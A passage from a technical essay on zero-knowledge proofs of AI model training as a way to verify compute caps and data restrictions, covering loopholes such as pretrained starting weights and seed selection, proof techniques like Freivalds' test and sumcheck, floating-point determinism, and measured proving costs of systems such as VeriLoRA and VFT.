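The proof shows only that the numbers satisfy the relation, not that the developer started at W₀, ran T steps, reached W_T and did nothing else. Similarly, someone who proves knowledge of a square root of 15 modulo 77 may have found 13 by trying every candidate, or may have picked 13 first and squared it to get 15. The proof looks the same either way, so the verifier can't tell how much effort the prover spent.

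Melissaris and colleagues' own system proves the training of XGBoost models, which consist of many small decision trees, without following the order of training. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each from the root down. The proof starts from the finished trees, checks each one from the leaves up, and can check them all in parallel. Melissaris and colleagues show mathematically that this check succeeds exactly when the model equals the output of the training algorithm on the committed data. An auditor can therefore verify this relationship between data and model, but it holds or fails regardless of what happened in the data centre.

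The developer needs every intermediate Wₜ to make the proof, so somebody must have computed them. A proof of training is therefore decent evidence that *at least* a certain amount of computation took place. That suits the setting of *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), where provers earn a reward for training models and a cheat tries to collect it without doing the training. A developer who breaks a compute limit does too much computation, so the auditor needs evidence that *at most* a certain amount took place. The proof doesn't provide this, because extra computation is consistent with all four conditions.

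### Initial weights that already contain a trained model

Suppose a cap forbids training beyond 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer secretly uses 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with weights V. It then declares a new run, commits to V as the initial weights W₀, and trains for another 10²⁵ FLOP on the committed data.

Every condition in the relation holds. The counter ends at 10²⁵, a tenth of the cap, although the computation behind the model comes to 9.1 × 10²⁶. The developer could even make the step size η almost zero, so that the declared run barely changed V. The developer wouldn't need to forge anything, because the proof would be valid and the statement true.

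Under Peigné and colleagues' proposal, the developer commits to the initial weights, W₀, by publishing their Merkle root before training, which stops it from swapping them later. But the root doesn't show whether W₀ was already trained. The commitment is designed to hide the weights, so the root of a trained model looks just like the root of random numbers.

An auditor could ask to see the initial weights, which are random numbers and so unlikely to be a trade secret. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) assumes that the verifier has the complete initial state, although its system keeps a signed record of the run and replays a sample of the steps instead of proving every step in zero knowledge. But for a model of Llama's size, the file of initial weights is about 810 gigabytes.

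A neater reply is to generate the initial weights from a short public seed σ inside the proof. That adds a fifth condition:

5. W₀ = Init(P, σ) and s₀ = 0.

Init is a fixed program that expands the seed into as many random numbers as the model needs. A 256-bit seed can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ starting points, which is a tiny fraction of the possible values of an 810-gigabyte weight file, with its roughly 6.5 trillion bits. The chance that any seed expands to V, or anything like it, is therefore negligible. The running averages also have to start at zero, because they take up at least as much space as the weights and could otherwise carry hidden information into the run.

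This completely fixes the flaw as far as the weights are concerned. All of the final model's learning happened during the T counted steps, so the starting weights can no longer carry over training from the secret run that produced V.

A developer that chooses its own random seed can run the whole procedure from ten different seeds and declare only the best result, leaving nine-tenths of the computation uncounted. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, warn that a prover who picks the seed can also bias the model, even while running the training algorithm correctly. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, the seed comes from the previous block of a blockchain, which provers can't predict. A model prepared beforehand then fails verification, and the prover has to train again with the new seed. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues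 similarly use public randomness to set the order of the training data, because a malicious order can plant hidden behaviour.

An outside seed also sets the earliest possible date for the declared run. The developer can still train other models before that date or alongside the declared run, and use what it learns from them, because it chooses the procedure and the data. A learning rate that took a thousand trial runs to find fits into a few bytes of P. The data can carry far more of this information, since 15.6 trillion tokens at two bytes each come to about 31 terabytes, many times the size of the model. A developer could fill the data set with text written by V, and the relation would treat it like any other text.

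If P is secret, someone also has to ensure that it can't contain a trained model disguised as a list of constants. Peigné and colleagues' procedure file is a structured list of operations and their dimensions, and a public program reads it. This should leave little room for a disguised model.

### Runs that start from an existing model

Condition 5 is too strict for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues allow a public pre-trained model as the starting point. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) makes public digests (fingerprints) of the starting weights, the final weights, the data and the policy the data must satisfy. An auditor can then identify the starting model without seeing its weights, if its digest is already known.

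For a compute limit, the counter then has to start at the existing model's total instead of zero. California's threshold includes later fine-tuning, so a developer that took a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent 3 × 10²⁵ more on it would exceed it. To prove this total, the developer needs a chain of proofs back to a seed, in which each run's initial commitment matches the previous run's final commitment. If the original developer never made a proof, the chain ends there, and the auditor has to rely on a published figure like Meta's.

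### The rest of the data centre

With a public seed, an accepted proof shows that the developer knows a sequence of training steps, within the limit, that leads from random initial weights to the committed weights. Auditors enforcing a limit on the developer as a whole, rather than on a single run, also want to know what its other chips were doing.

A proof about a declared model can't reveal another model that the developer trained and never declared, because the undeclared model has no commitment and no statement. The comparison with an election is weak here, since a ballot that is never cast changes nothing, while an undeclared model can be as capable as the declared one. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* treats showing the absence of frontier training as a separate problem. Its protocols cover the workloads of a whole data centre and test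 for a property that, the paper argues, inference has naturally and frontier training can't have.

The developer could also prove one model compliant and sell access to another. Garg and colleagues would prevent this with *proofs of inference*, which show that an answer came from the committed weights. An election doesn't need a separate proof to establish this kind of link.

### A property of the final weights

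The developer could also leave out the steps altogether and prove something about the result. With Q standing for any test that the two sides agree on, the relation is

{((c_T, Q), (W_T, r)) : c_T = Com(W_T; r) and W_T passes Q}.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) draws the same distinction, between proofs that cover each update step and audits that certify a property of training. For example, Q could be the model's error on texts that an auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights, as Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose in *zkLLMPoT*. For problems simple enough to have a well-defined optimum, Tan and colleagues' 2025 test measures how far the model is from it. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) introduce a test that repeatedly makes small changes to the weights and measures how sharply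 the error changes, because models whose error stays stable tend to do better on new data.

The size of such a proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps, which makes it attractive for large models. But the proof is useless for enforcing a compute limit. Someone who stole the weights could make the same proof as the developer who used 10²⁶ FLOP to train them, since Q gives the same result for both. An unusually low error would suggest a lot of training, but a large, wasteful run could also end with a mediocre error.

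This relation is the closest in form to the ballot proof, which also checks a hidden value without regard to where it came from. That works for ballots because election law is about the ballots and leaves voters free to choose however they like. A law about what models can do might work similarly. The EU's threshold is partly such a law already, since crossing 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities". If regulators had tests they trusted, a proof about the weights could give direct evidence about those capabilities.

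### Claims about data

Proofs support limits on data somewhat better than limits on compute, because condition 2 requires every batch to come from D, and the developer must have a Merkle path for each entry. Together with a public seed, these requirements ensure that no data outside the committed list entered the declared run directly. Statistical methods that need less computation can't guarantee this. Some of them test whether a model has memorised its declared data in the declared order, but Liu and Sharma point out that a model can pass such a test even if the developer added other data.

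**Counting.** A cap on the size of D is easy to prove once the rule defines what it counts. If every leaf of the Merkle tree holds one token, a tree with 44 layers of hashing has room for at most 2⁴⁴, or about 17.6 trillion, tokens. If the leaves were documents instead, a developer could stay under the cap by joining short documents into long ones. The rule also has to specify whether repeated passes over the same tokens count, because a run that goes through four trillion tokens four times processes sixteen trillion.

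**Showing that a forbidden text is absent.** Suppose a rule forbids a particular text X. The developer can sort its entries by their hashes before building the tree, and prove once that the whole list is in order. If the hashes are 12, 31, 57 and 80, and X has the hash 44, the developer proves that 31 and 57 are neighbours in the tree. X would have to be between them, so it isn't in the list.

Proving that the list is in order takes a lot of work because the proof covers every entry. After that, proving that an item is absent takes only two Merkle paths. Peigné and colleagues estimate about 1,500 constraints for a path with 30 layers, so two paths with 44 layers would need about 4,400, far fewer than the roughly 100,000 for an encrypted ballot with ten candidates.

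However, a hash matches only exact copies. A developer that changes one comma in X gets a different hash and can then truthfully prove that X is absent. Liu and Sharma's system also lets verifiers check whether a sample was in the training data, and it uses a rolling hash so that they can search for any fragment of a text. This detects a copied paragraph inside an edited document, but not a paraphrase.

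**Permitted sources only.** A rule could instead require every entry to carry a valid signature from an approved source. Whether a signature is valid is a fixed yes-or-no question, so this rule is fairly close to the ballot example. But preparing the data for training can break the signatures. Balan and colleagues explain that cropping or resizing an image breaks the camera's original C2PA signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then the auditor has to trust the software. Developers also clean, convert and cut up nearly everything they train on, and Balan and colleagues found that current pipelines don't make this stage fully verifiable. Without a proof for this stage, the signatures cover only the original files, not the processed versions the model trains on.

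Research on proofs of training mostly avoids this problem by assuming that the data set is authenticated. Tan and colleagues (2026) state this assumption, note that earlier work also makes it, and exclude from their threat model a provider who freely chooses or forges the data, which is the kind of provider a regulator needs to worry about.

**Nothing similar to X.** Copyright holders and biosecurity officials would usually want to exclude paraphrases, translations and close imitations as well. No fixed mathematical test separates these from innocent texts. The parties have to choose a classifier G, a program that labels each entry as acceptable or not, and write it into the statement:

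for every entry d in D, G(d) = "acceptable".

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried a version of this for copyright. Their program reduces each training image to a list of numerical features and proves that these differ enough from the features of the copyright holder's image. On a data set of 1,020 flower pictures, the audit cost $108, about ten cents a picture. At that price, auditing ten billion documents would cost about a billion dollars.

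*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also writes its data policy into the statement being proved, including quotas, so a run with a forbidden sample or an exceeded quota has no valid proof. Peigné and colleagues propose a way to check quotas with less computation, which is to run the classifier on a random sample of entries inside the proof and use a statistical bound for the rest. Hoeffding's inequality implies that with about 69,000 random entries, the chance that the true share of flagged entries exceeds the observed share by more than one percentage point is below one in a million, regardless of the size of the data set.

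Sampling is much less useful for a ban. If one document in a million is forbidden, a data set of ten billion documents contains ten thousand forbidden ones, but a sample of 69,000 will miss them all about 93% of the time. To enforce a ban on dangerous biological texts, the developer would have to run the classifier on every document.

Even then, the auditor learns only that G accepted each entry. If G misses a text that any biologist would recognise as dangerous, the statement is still true. Ballots don't have this problem, because the law defines a valid vote as one that passes the 0-or-1 test.

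Publishing the rule early also lets a developer rewrite a forbidden text until G accepts it. Elections don't have this problem, because a voter gains nothing by studying the rule. The auditor could keep G secret until the developer has committed to its data, but then the developer has to assemble trillions of tokens without knowing exactly which ones the rule will exclude.

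## Turning neural-network arithmetic into constraints

Most of the computation in a proof of training goes to showing that each set of weights Wₜ follows correctly from Wₜ₋₁. To show this, the developer has to write a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update as constraints. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which proof systems can check very efficiently when the numbers are integers. But developers train on GPUs, chips that normally use rounded floating-point numbers, and this difference causes most of the difficulty.

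### Numbers in a finite field

Most proof systems calculate in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and all arithmetic is modulo p. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, field elements are about 256 bits wide in proofs that use elliptic curves, and 31 to 64 bits wide in some newer systems. Field arithmetic is exact, so the order of additions never affects the result.

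The prover converts a fractional weight such as 1.3 to a whole number by multiplying it by a fixed scale and rounding. With a scale of 16, 1.3 becomes 21 and 2.25 becomes 36. Multiplying 21 by 36 gives 756, which includes the scale twice, so the prover divides it by 16 and rounds to 47. This represents 2.9375, whereas the exact product is 2.925.

A field has no operation for dividing and rounding. The prover therefore adds the quotient and the remainder to the witness, and the proof checks that

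21 × 36 = 16 × 47 + 4.

It also has to check that the remainder is between 0 and 15, because a quotient of 46 with a remainder of 20 would also satisfy the equation. The prover shows this by writing the remainder as four binary digits, as with the committed FLOP total. The quotient needs a limit as well. The field stores −3 as p − 3, so without a limit a negative number would look the same as a very large positive one.

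*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), an early proof system for neural-network training, used this method for both the forward and backward passes.

### Freivalds' test

Checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing it. Take these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50].

The prover claims that A × B = C. In Freivalds' test, the verifier multiplies both sides by a random vector r instead of recomputing C.

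1. The verifier picks r = (2, 3).
2. B × r = (10 + 18, 14 + 24) = (28, 38).
3. A × (B × r) = (28 + 76, 84 + 152) = (104, 236).
4. C × r = (38 + 66, 86 + 150) = (104, 236), so the verifier accepts.

If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, step 4 would have given (104, 239) and the verifier would have rejected the claim. The check would miss this error only if the second entry of r were 0. When the verifier picks r at random from a field with p elements, any wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p.

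The test saves no work for matrices this small, but the saving grows with their size. Peigné and colleagues give the example of the query projection, one of the matrix products in each layer of Llama 3.1 405B. For 2,048 tokens, it multiplies a 2,048 × 16,384 matrix by a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix. Recomputing the product takes about 550 billion multiplications, while Freivalds' test takes about 336 million, about 1,600 times fewer.

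If the matrices are secret, the prover commits to all three before learning r. The constraints then cover the test instead of the full multiplication.

### The sumcheck protocol

Many proof systems for neural networks check matrix products with the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It reduces a claim about a long sum of a polynomial's values to a claim about the polynomial's value at a single random point.

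The bottom-right entry of C is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The line a(x) = 3 + x equals 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1, and the line b(x) = 6 + 2x equals 6 and 8 at the same points. The claim is therefore that a(x) × b(x), summed over x = 0 and x = 1, equals 50.

1. The prover sends p(x) = 18 + 12x + 2x² and claims that it equals a(x) × b(x).
2. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and checks that p(5) = 128 equals a(5) × b(5) = 8 × 16 = 128.

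A prover who claimed 51 would have to send a different polynomial to pass step 2. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so checking at a random point from a large field would almost certainly expose the false one.

The protocol checks a sum of 2ᵛ terms in v rounds, and each round halves the number of terms left. Every entry in Llama's query projection is a sum of 16,384 = 2¹⁴ products, so checking one takes 14 rounds. The probability that the verifier accepts a false claim is at most 28 divided by the number of possible challenges.

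The verifier first combines all the entries of C into one number using random weights, similar to r in Freivalds' test, so that one check covers the whole matrix. At the end, the verifier needs only one value computed from each committed matrix, and the prover can supply that value along with a short proof that it is correct.

The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, links sumchecks by turning a claim about each layer's output into a claim about its input. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, explain that many systems use it because neural networks are also built in layers. Sun and colleagues instead have the prover commit to the values between layers. The prover can then combine the checks for many layers and training steps, regardless of the order in which the computer ran those layers and steps.

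### Activations, softmax and lookup tables

Between matrix products, a network applies an *activation function* to each number. One of the simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. In zkDL, the prover writes each input in binary, with one digit b that is 1 if the input is negative. The output is (1 − b) times the input. The backward pass keeps the gradient where the input was positive and sets it to 0 where the input was negative, so the prover can reuse b.

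Language models often use smoother functions, such as GELU and SiLU, for which a single digit isn't enough. But BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, has only 65,536 possible values, so a table can list the function's output for every input. A *lookup argument* proves that every input–output pair the prover used appears in the table. Peigné and colleagues estimate about 15 constraints per lookup. The backward pass needs another table for the function's derivative, and both tables must match the GPU's output for every input.

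Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Peigné and colleagues compute softmax in the 32-bit format FP32, for which a table of results for every possible input would need over four billion entries. They instead propose dedicated sets of constraints, about 250 for an exponential and 200 for a division.

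### The backward pass and the optimiser

If the forward pass computes C = A × B, the backward pass receives a matrix G, which gives the effect of each entry of C on the error. It then computes two more products:

- G × Bᵀ, the gradient for A
- Aᵀ × G, the gradient for B

Bᵀ is B *transposed*, with its rows and columns swapped. Each forward product leads to two backward products, each with as many multiplications as the forward one. Freivalds' test and sumcheck work for these products too.

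The optimiser, the program that updates the weights, also uses square roots and divisions. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and of the gradient's square, u. It changes the weight roughly in proportion to m / √u. To prove a square root in integers, the prover supplies an integer s and shows that s² ≤ u < (s + 1)². For u = 30, only s = 5 fits. Division again needs a quotient and a remainder.

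Peigné and colleagues estimate that each square root or division in FP32 takes about 200 constraints. These operations add little to the total, because Adam needs only one of each per weight in each step, while a batch of 16 million tokens involves each weight in about 48 million multiplications.

All the parts of a training step can therefore be written as constraints, but Peigné and colleagues knew of no zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the GPU's own number formats. They consider building such a proof the riskiest milestone in their plan, and their first target is a transformer with a million parameters.

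### Why a GPU's results depend on the order of addition

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits and FP32 keeps 24. When a GPU multiplies matrices in BF16, it usually adds up the products in FP32 and rounds as it goes.

Rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. In a toy format with two significant decimal digits, 100 + 4 rounds back to 100, so adding 4 twice still gives 100. Adding the two 4s first gives 100 + 8 = 108, which rounds to 110. In FP32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice also changes nothing, while adding 2 once gives 16,777,218.

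A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads, and programmers usually can't control the order in which it adds the threads' results. Two runs of the same program on the same hardware can therefore give slightly different answers.

This breaks Freivalds' test. Suppose a machine using the two-digit format checks the earlier example and rounds after each operation. C is exact because none of its entries has more than two digits, and B × r is still (28, 38). The second entry of each side is now as follows.

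| Side | Products after rounding | Sum | Rounded sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A × (B × r) | 84 and 150 (from 152) | 234 | 230 |
| C × r | 86 and 150 | 236 | 240 |

The verifier rejects a correct product. Using exact arithmetic in the test wouldn't help, because the GPU also rounds the entries of C, so they differ from the exact product. Peigné and colleagues considered converting every floating-point number to a long exact integer. They estimate that this would make each operation take about 121 times as much work, and the proof would still need a separate check of the rounding.

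Most existing systems avoid the problem by proving a different calculation. All the provers measured in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* first convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers, then recompute everything in the field. Peigné and colleagues find this acceptable for a single answer from a finished model, but not for training. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences carry forward, and after 975,000 steps the recomputed weights would differ from the GPU's. The proof would then be valid only for a different model from the one the developer sells.

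### Training in integers

The developer could remove the mismatch by training in integers from the start. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips can multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in 32-bit integers without rounding. The order of addition then doesn't affect the result, and Freivalds' test works directly.

The sums would fit into a small field. In the forward pass of Llama 3.1 405B, the longest sums in the layers have 53,248 terms. Each term is a product of two 8-bit integers and is at most 128 × 128 in magnitude, so every sum is within 873 million of zero. A 31-bit field can represent numbers up to about a billion on either side of zero.

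In exchange, the developer gives up the number formats it would otherwise choose, which may reduce the model's quality. In June 2026, Peigné and colleagues wrote that no frontier model used 8-bit integers for its whole pre-training. They noted a trend towards shorter formats, FP8 and FP4, but these are still floating-point. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that small language models give nearly the same output when converted to 12-bit integers after training. It is still an open question whether such integer formats preserve accuracy during training.

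### Writing the floating-point rules as constraints

Peigné and colleagues would keep the training format and prove that the GPU's actual floating-point operations were done correctly. Their constraints split each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, which are all integers. To check a multiplication, the proof adds the exponents and multiplies the digits. To check an addition, it shifts the digits to a common exponent, adds them and confirms that the GPU rounded the result correctly.

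Peigné and colleagues estimate about 90 constraints for one multiplication and the addition that follows it, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. They hope better designs could reduce this to between 30 and 50. A fixed-point multiplication takes one constraint before any rescaling.

More importantly, Freivalds' test and ordinary sumcheck no longer apply, so the proof has to check each sum term by term. Fully checking one matrix product, the query projection in one of Llama's 126 layers, would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints, so Peigné and colleagues check only a random sample of entries. Different makes of GPU also add numbers in different orders and handle very small numbers differently, so each make needs its own constraints.

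### Accepting approximately correct results

A third possibility is to prove that a result is close to the correct one. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) replaces each equality in sumcheck with a check that two numbers differ by no more than a small tolerance. The prover and verifier can then use ordinary floating-point arithmetic if it is precise enough.

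The tolerance makes cheating easier. Two different quadratics are equal at no more than two points, but they can be close at many, so a prover can start with a large error and shrink it a little in each round. Bitan and colleagues show that a claim with an error larger than Δ passes with a probability of at most

vd / |S| + 2ᵛ × ((v + 1)δ / Δ)^(1/c).

Here v is the number of rounds, d is the degree of the polynomial in each variable, |S| is the number of possible challenges and δ is the tolerance. When the protocol uses complex numbers, which give the better bound, c is about 2d. The first term is the ordinary sumcheck bound, and the second is small only if Δ is far larger than δ.

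For a sum of 2³⁰ products, Bitan and colleagues calculate that Δ must be 2¹¹¹ times δ for the verifier to reject a bad claim half the time, and 2²²⁷ times δ to reduce the chance of missing one to about one in a billion. The parties therefore need at least 111 more binary digits of precision than the accuracy they want to prove. FP32 has only 24 binary digits of precision in total, so the prover would have to recompute the sums at much higher precision than the GPU used in training.

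Bitan and colleagues' method covered single sums. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extended it to whole circuits of additions and multiplications, and gave a zero-knowledge version. The extra precision this requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the circuit. Exponentials and roots would still need separate treatment. To turn the approximate protocol into a SNARK, cryptographers would also need a commitment scheme that tolerates small errors, which Bitan and colleagues left as an open problem.

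An approximate proof also gives a dishonest developer some room to steer the weights. Suppose an auditor accepts any new weight within one BF16 rounding error of the correct value, or about 0.004 for a weight near 1. The developer could move that weight by a full unit in 256 steps by using the whole tolerance in the same direction each time. In a run of 975,000 steps, it could gradually replace the declared model with one it had trained in secret. If the auditor allowed only FP32 rounding errors, the same weight could drift by about 0.06 over the whole run. An approximate proof therefore needs both a tolerance for each step and a limit on how far errors can accumulate when the developer chooses their direction.

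### Making training repeatable

A bit-exact proof of floating-point training needs a fixed order for every addition. The developer can't store every intermediate value from a large run, so it has to repeat a step to prove it. If the repeated step gives different bits, the values won't match the original commitments, and an honest developer will fail the check. Peigné and colleagues therefore propose that the developer commit to the order of addition before training and use *deterministic* software, which gives the same bits every time.

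They measured the cost by training Llama 7B, an older and much smaller model, on eight H100 GPUs.

| Sequence length (tokens) | Normal time per step | Deterministic time per step | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time in deterministic mode comes from the backward pass of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. That pass takes 23% to 82% longer, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. Making ordinary matrix products deterministic adds only about 0.8% to the time for the whole training step.

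These figures come from a single machine, and the overhead could be larger in a frontier run. Large runs often use *tensor parallelism*, which splits individual matrices among the GPUs in a machine and then adds up their partial results. For transfers above 128 megabytes, Peigné and colleagues found that the fast method wasn't deterministic, and the deterministic alternatives lost 64% or 89% of the communication bandwidth. They expect the effect on total training time to be smaller, because GPUs can communicate and calculate at the same time, but they haven't measured it in a full run. They propose writing special software to avoid the loss.

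Deterministic software can't prevent hardware faults, either. Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error. Peigné and colleagues cite studies that put the rate at about one in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, and they estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have roughly 100 to 1,000 such faults. A strict proof would fail at each affected step even if the developer had done nothing wrong, so the rules would need to handle these errors without excusing deliberate ones.

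### Whether a compute limit needs correct entries

None of this arithmetic affects the compute count. Multiplying an m × d matrix by a d × n matrix takes about 2mdn FLOP, whatever numbers the matrices contain. For example, the query projection always takes about 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP for 2,048 tokens. Peigné and colleagues' counter therefore needs only the dimensions in their procedure file.

A developer could therefore prove that a list of matrix shapes adds up to less than 10²⁶ FLOP without proving that any multiplication was done correctly. But this would be little better than committing to a total, because the developer could list the shapes for a small run and attach the weights from a large one. The developer also has to prove that the matrix entries are correct, because they are the evidence that the declared operations, applied to the committed data, produced these weights.

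For the same reason, an auditor who cares only about compute can't accept roughly correct entries. A missing layer or a wrong batch would probably cause errors far larger than rounding, but a developer could steer its weights slightly at every step and stay within the rounding tolerance.

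## What it costs to prove training

The proof systems that researchers have tested on neural-network training first convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers, so the tests measure the computing resources needed for an easier version of the problem. The largest models tested have about 13 billion parameters, almost all of which stayed fixed during training.

### Small models

In 2023, Garg and colleagues built the first practical proof of training, for logistic regression. This kind of model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. In a comparison by Liang and colleagues, the prover needs 3,690 seconds for the commitments and 600 seconds for the proof when the model has about 1,000 weights. The proof is 350 megabytes and takes 30 seconds to check.

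Sun and colleagues ran their system, zkDL, on a GPU. For a network with eight layers and 10 million weights, trained on batches of 64 small pictures, the prover took less than a second per step. It saves time by stacking similar calculations. If 100 matrix products have the same shape, the prover puts them into one three-dimensional array and proves them all with one sumcheck, so the proof grows much more slowly than the number of steps. But the prover needs the values from all the stacked steps at once, and the two parties have to agree on the number of steps before training.

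Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, does not require a fixed number of training steps. It was tested on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 pictures. The first version took 22 minutes to prove each step. For a later version, Liang and colleagues list 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, plus 218 seconds for commitments. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the run. At 882 seconds per step, proving 975,000 steps, as many as in a Llama-sized run, would take 27 years even for this small model, not counting the commitments.

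### Folding many steps into one proof

If each training step had its own proof, the auditor of a Llama-sized run would have to check 975,000 proofs. Kaizen avoids this with *recursion*, in which each new proof also covers the previous one.

1. After the first step, the prover makes a proof π₁ that W₁ follows correctly from W₀.
2. After the second step, it makes a proof π₂ of a longer statement: W₂ follows correctly from W₁, and the prover has a valid proof π₁ for W₁.
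3. After every later step t, it makes πₜ from πₜ₋₁ in the same way.

To prove that the previous proof is valid, the prover writes the verifier's checking program as constraints and puts that proof into the witness. The auditor then checks only the last proof, because a prover that got an earlier step wrong couldn't have made a valid proof for that step or any later one.

Recursion only helps if checking a proof takes much less work than making one, since every step includes a check. Kaizen therefore uses proofs and commitments adapted to be easy to check inside another proof. This made its prover 43 times faster than with a general-purpose recursive proof and cut memory use to at most 1/224 as much.

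VFT, the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, joins proofs in pairs instead, much as a Merkle tree joins hashes. The proof for each step includes a hash of the weights before the step and another of the weights after it. To join two neighbouring proofs, the prover creates a new proof that both are valid and that the last hash of the first matches the first hash of the second. The prover then joins the new proofs in pairs and repeats the process until one proof is left. For 975,000 steps, this takes 20 layers.

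Joining the proofs of training steps takes much less time than making them. VFT's prover folded 10,000 step proofs in 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, whereas making them at 16.8 seconds each would take almost two days. Recursion saves work for the auditor, but the prover still has to prove every step. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that proving a whole training process takes work in proportion to the number of iterations.

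### Fine-tuning steps for language models

For language models, researchers have so far concentrated on *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, a way to fine-tune with less computation. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the frozen one. A frozen matrix of 5,120 × 5,120 has about 26 million weights. At rank 8, the thin matrices are 5,120 × 8 and 8 × 5,120, and have 81,920 weights in total. The developer still has to run the whole model forwards and carry the error back through it, skipping only the gradients for the frozen weights. This reduces the work from about 6 FLOP per weight per token to about 4.

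Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoRA*, proved LoRA steps for six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using one Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. With one text per batch, the proof took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for the largest. Committing to the model's weights took another 156 to 554 seconds, and the commitments occupied 136 to 233 megabytes. Checking the proofs took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. VeriLoRA doesn't use recursion, so each step has its own set of proofs.

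Liao and colleagues report that an ordinary fine-tuning step took 0.89 seconds for their model with 3 billion parameters, while the proof took 121.93 seconds, or 137 times as long. They describe proving as about three orders of magnitude slower, which is a larger factor than their timings show.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives November 2026 measurements in which VeriLoRA took 253 seconds to prove one step for a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. Checking the proof took 40 seconds, far longer than Liao and colleagues report. The stated slowdown is 11,100 times, which implies that an ordinary step takes 23 milliseconds. An A100 would need about 180 milliseconds for the whole model even at its peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the baseline probably covers only part of the model. Proving the step takes about 1,400 times as long as those 180 milliseconds. A slowdown of a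 thousand times is therefore a reasonable round figure, though the actual factor depends on how efficiently the ordinary run uses its GPUs.

VFT appears to be much faster. With 2,048 tokens and two to four 80-gigabyte GPUs, its prover took 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. The proof for each step is 220 kilobytes. The final proof for a run is 4.1 megabytes and takes 181 milliseconds to check.

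These times are hard to interpret, partly because VFT doesn't report the size of the language model. Doubling the rank almost doubled the proving time, but the rank should hardly matter if the proof covers all the arithmetic in the frozen model, because the thin matrices are such a small part of the whole. VFT's formula for the number of constraints has terms for the trainable weights and attention, but none for the frozen matrices. The proof may therefore cover only a small part of the model's computation, so VeriLoRA is the better guide to how long it takes to prove a full step.

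### Where the time and memory go

AI chips have special units for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers quickly. Proofs based on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits, so a GPU has to split each multiplication into many smaller integer multiplications. Until recently, no prover used the special units for these.

The prover also has to account for all the intermediate values in a step, including every layer's outputs and gradients. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. This works on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover handles the layers one after another.

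Each sumcheck ends with the prover *opening* its commitments, which means proving that certain values come from the committed matrices. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* separates the time VeriLoRA spends opening the fixed weights from the time it spends on the intermediate values. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are below.

| Length of text (tokens) | Whole proof | Opening the weights | Opening intermediate values |
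|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38 s | 11.5 s | 6.2 s |
| 2,048 | 253 s | 11.5 s | 54.6 s |

The time spent on the weights didn't depend on the length of the text, but the time spent on the intermediate values rose almost ninefold from the short text to the long one. Lookup arguments took another 27% to 39% of the time. Recomputing the model in field arithmetic took about 4% for the short text and 16% for the long one.

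Other provers divide their time differently. In zkLLM, a system for proving inference, recomputing the model took 44% of the time at 2,048 tokens. Engineers could not make all these systems fast by speeding up a single operation.

Memory limits which models a prover can handle. A VeriLoRA step for a model with 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens needed at least 45 gigabytes of memory at once, too much for a 40-gigabyte card. The step took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte card. Moving data between memories took at most 8% of the time in the measurements that include it.

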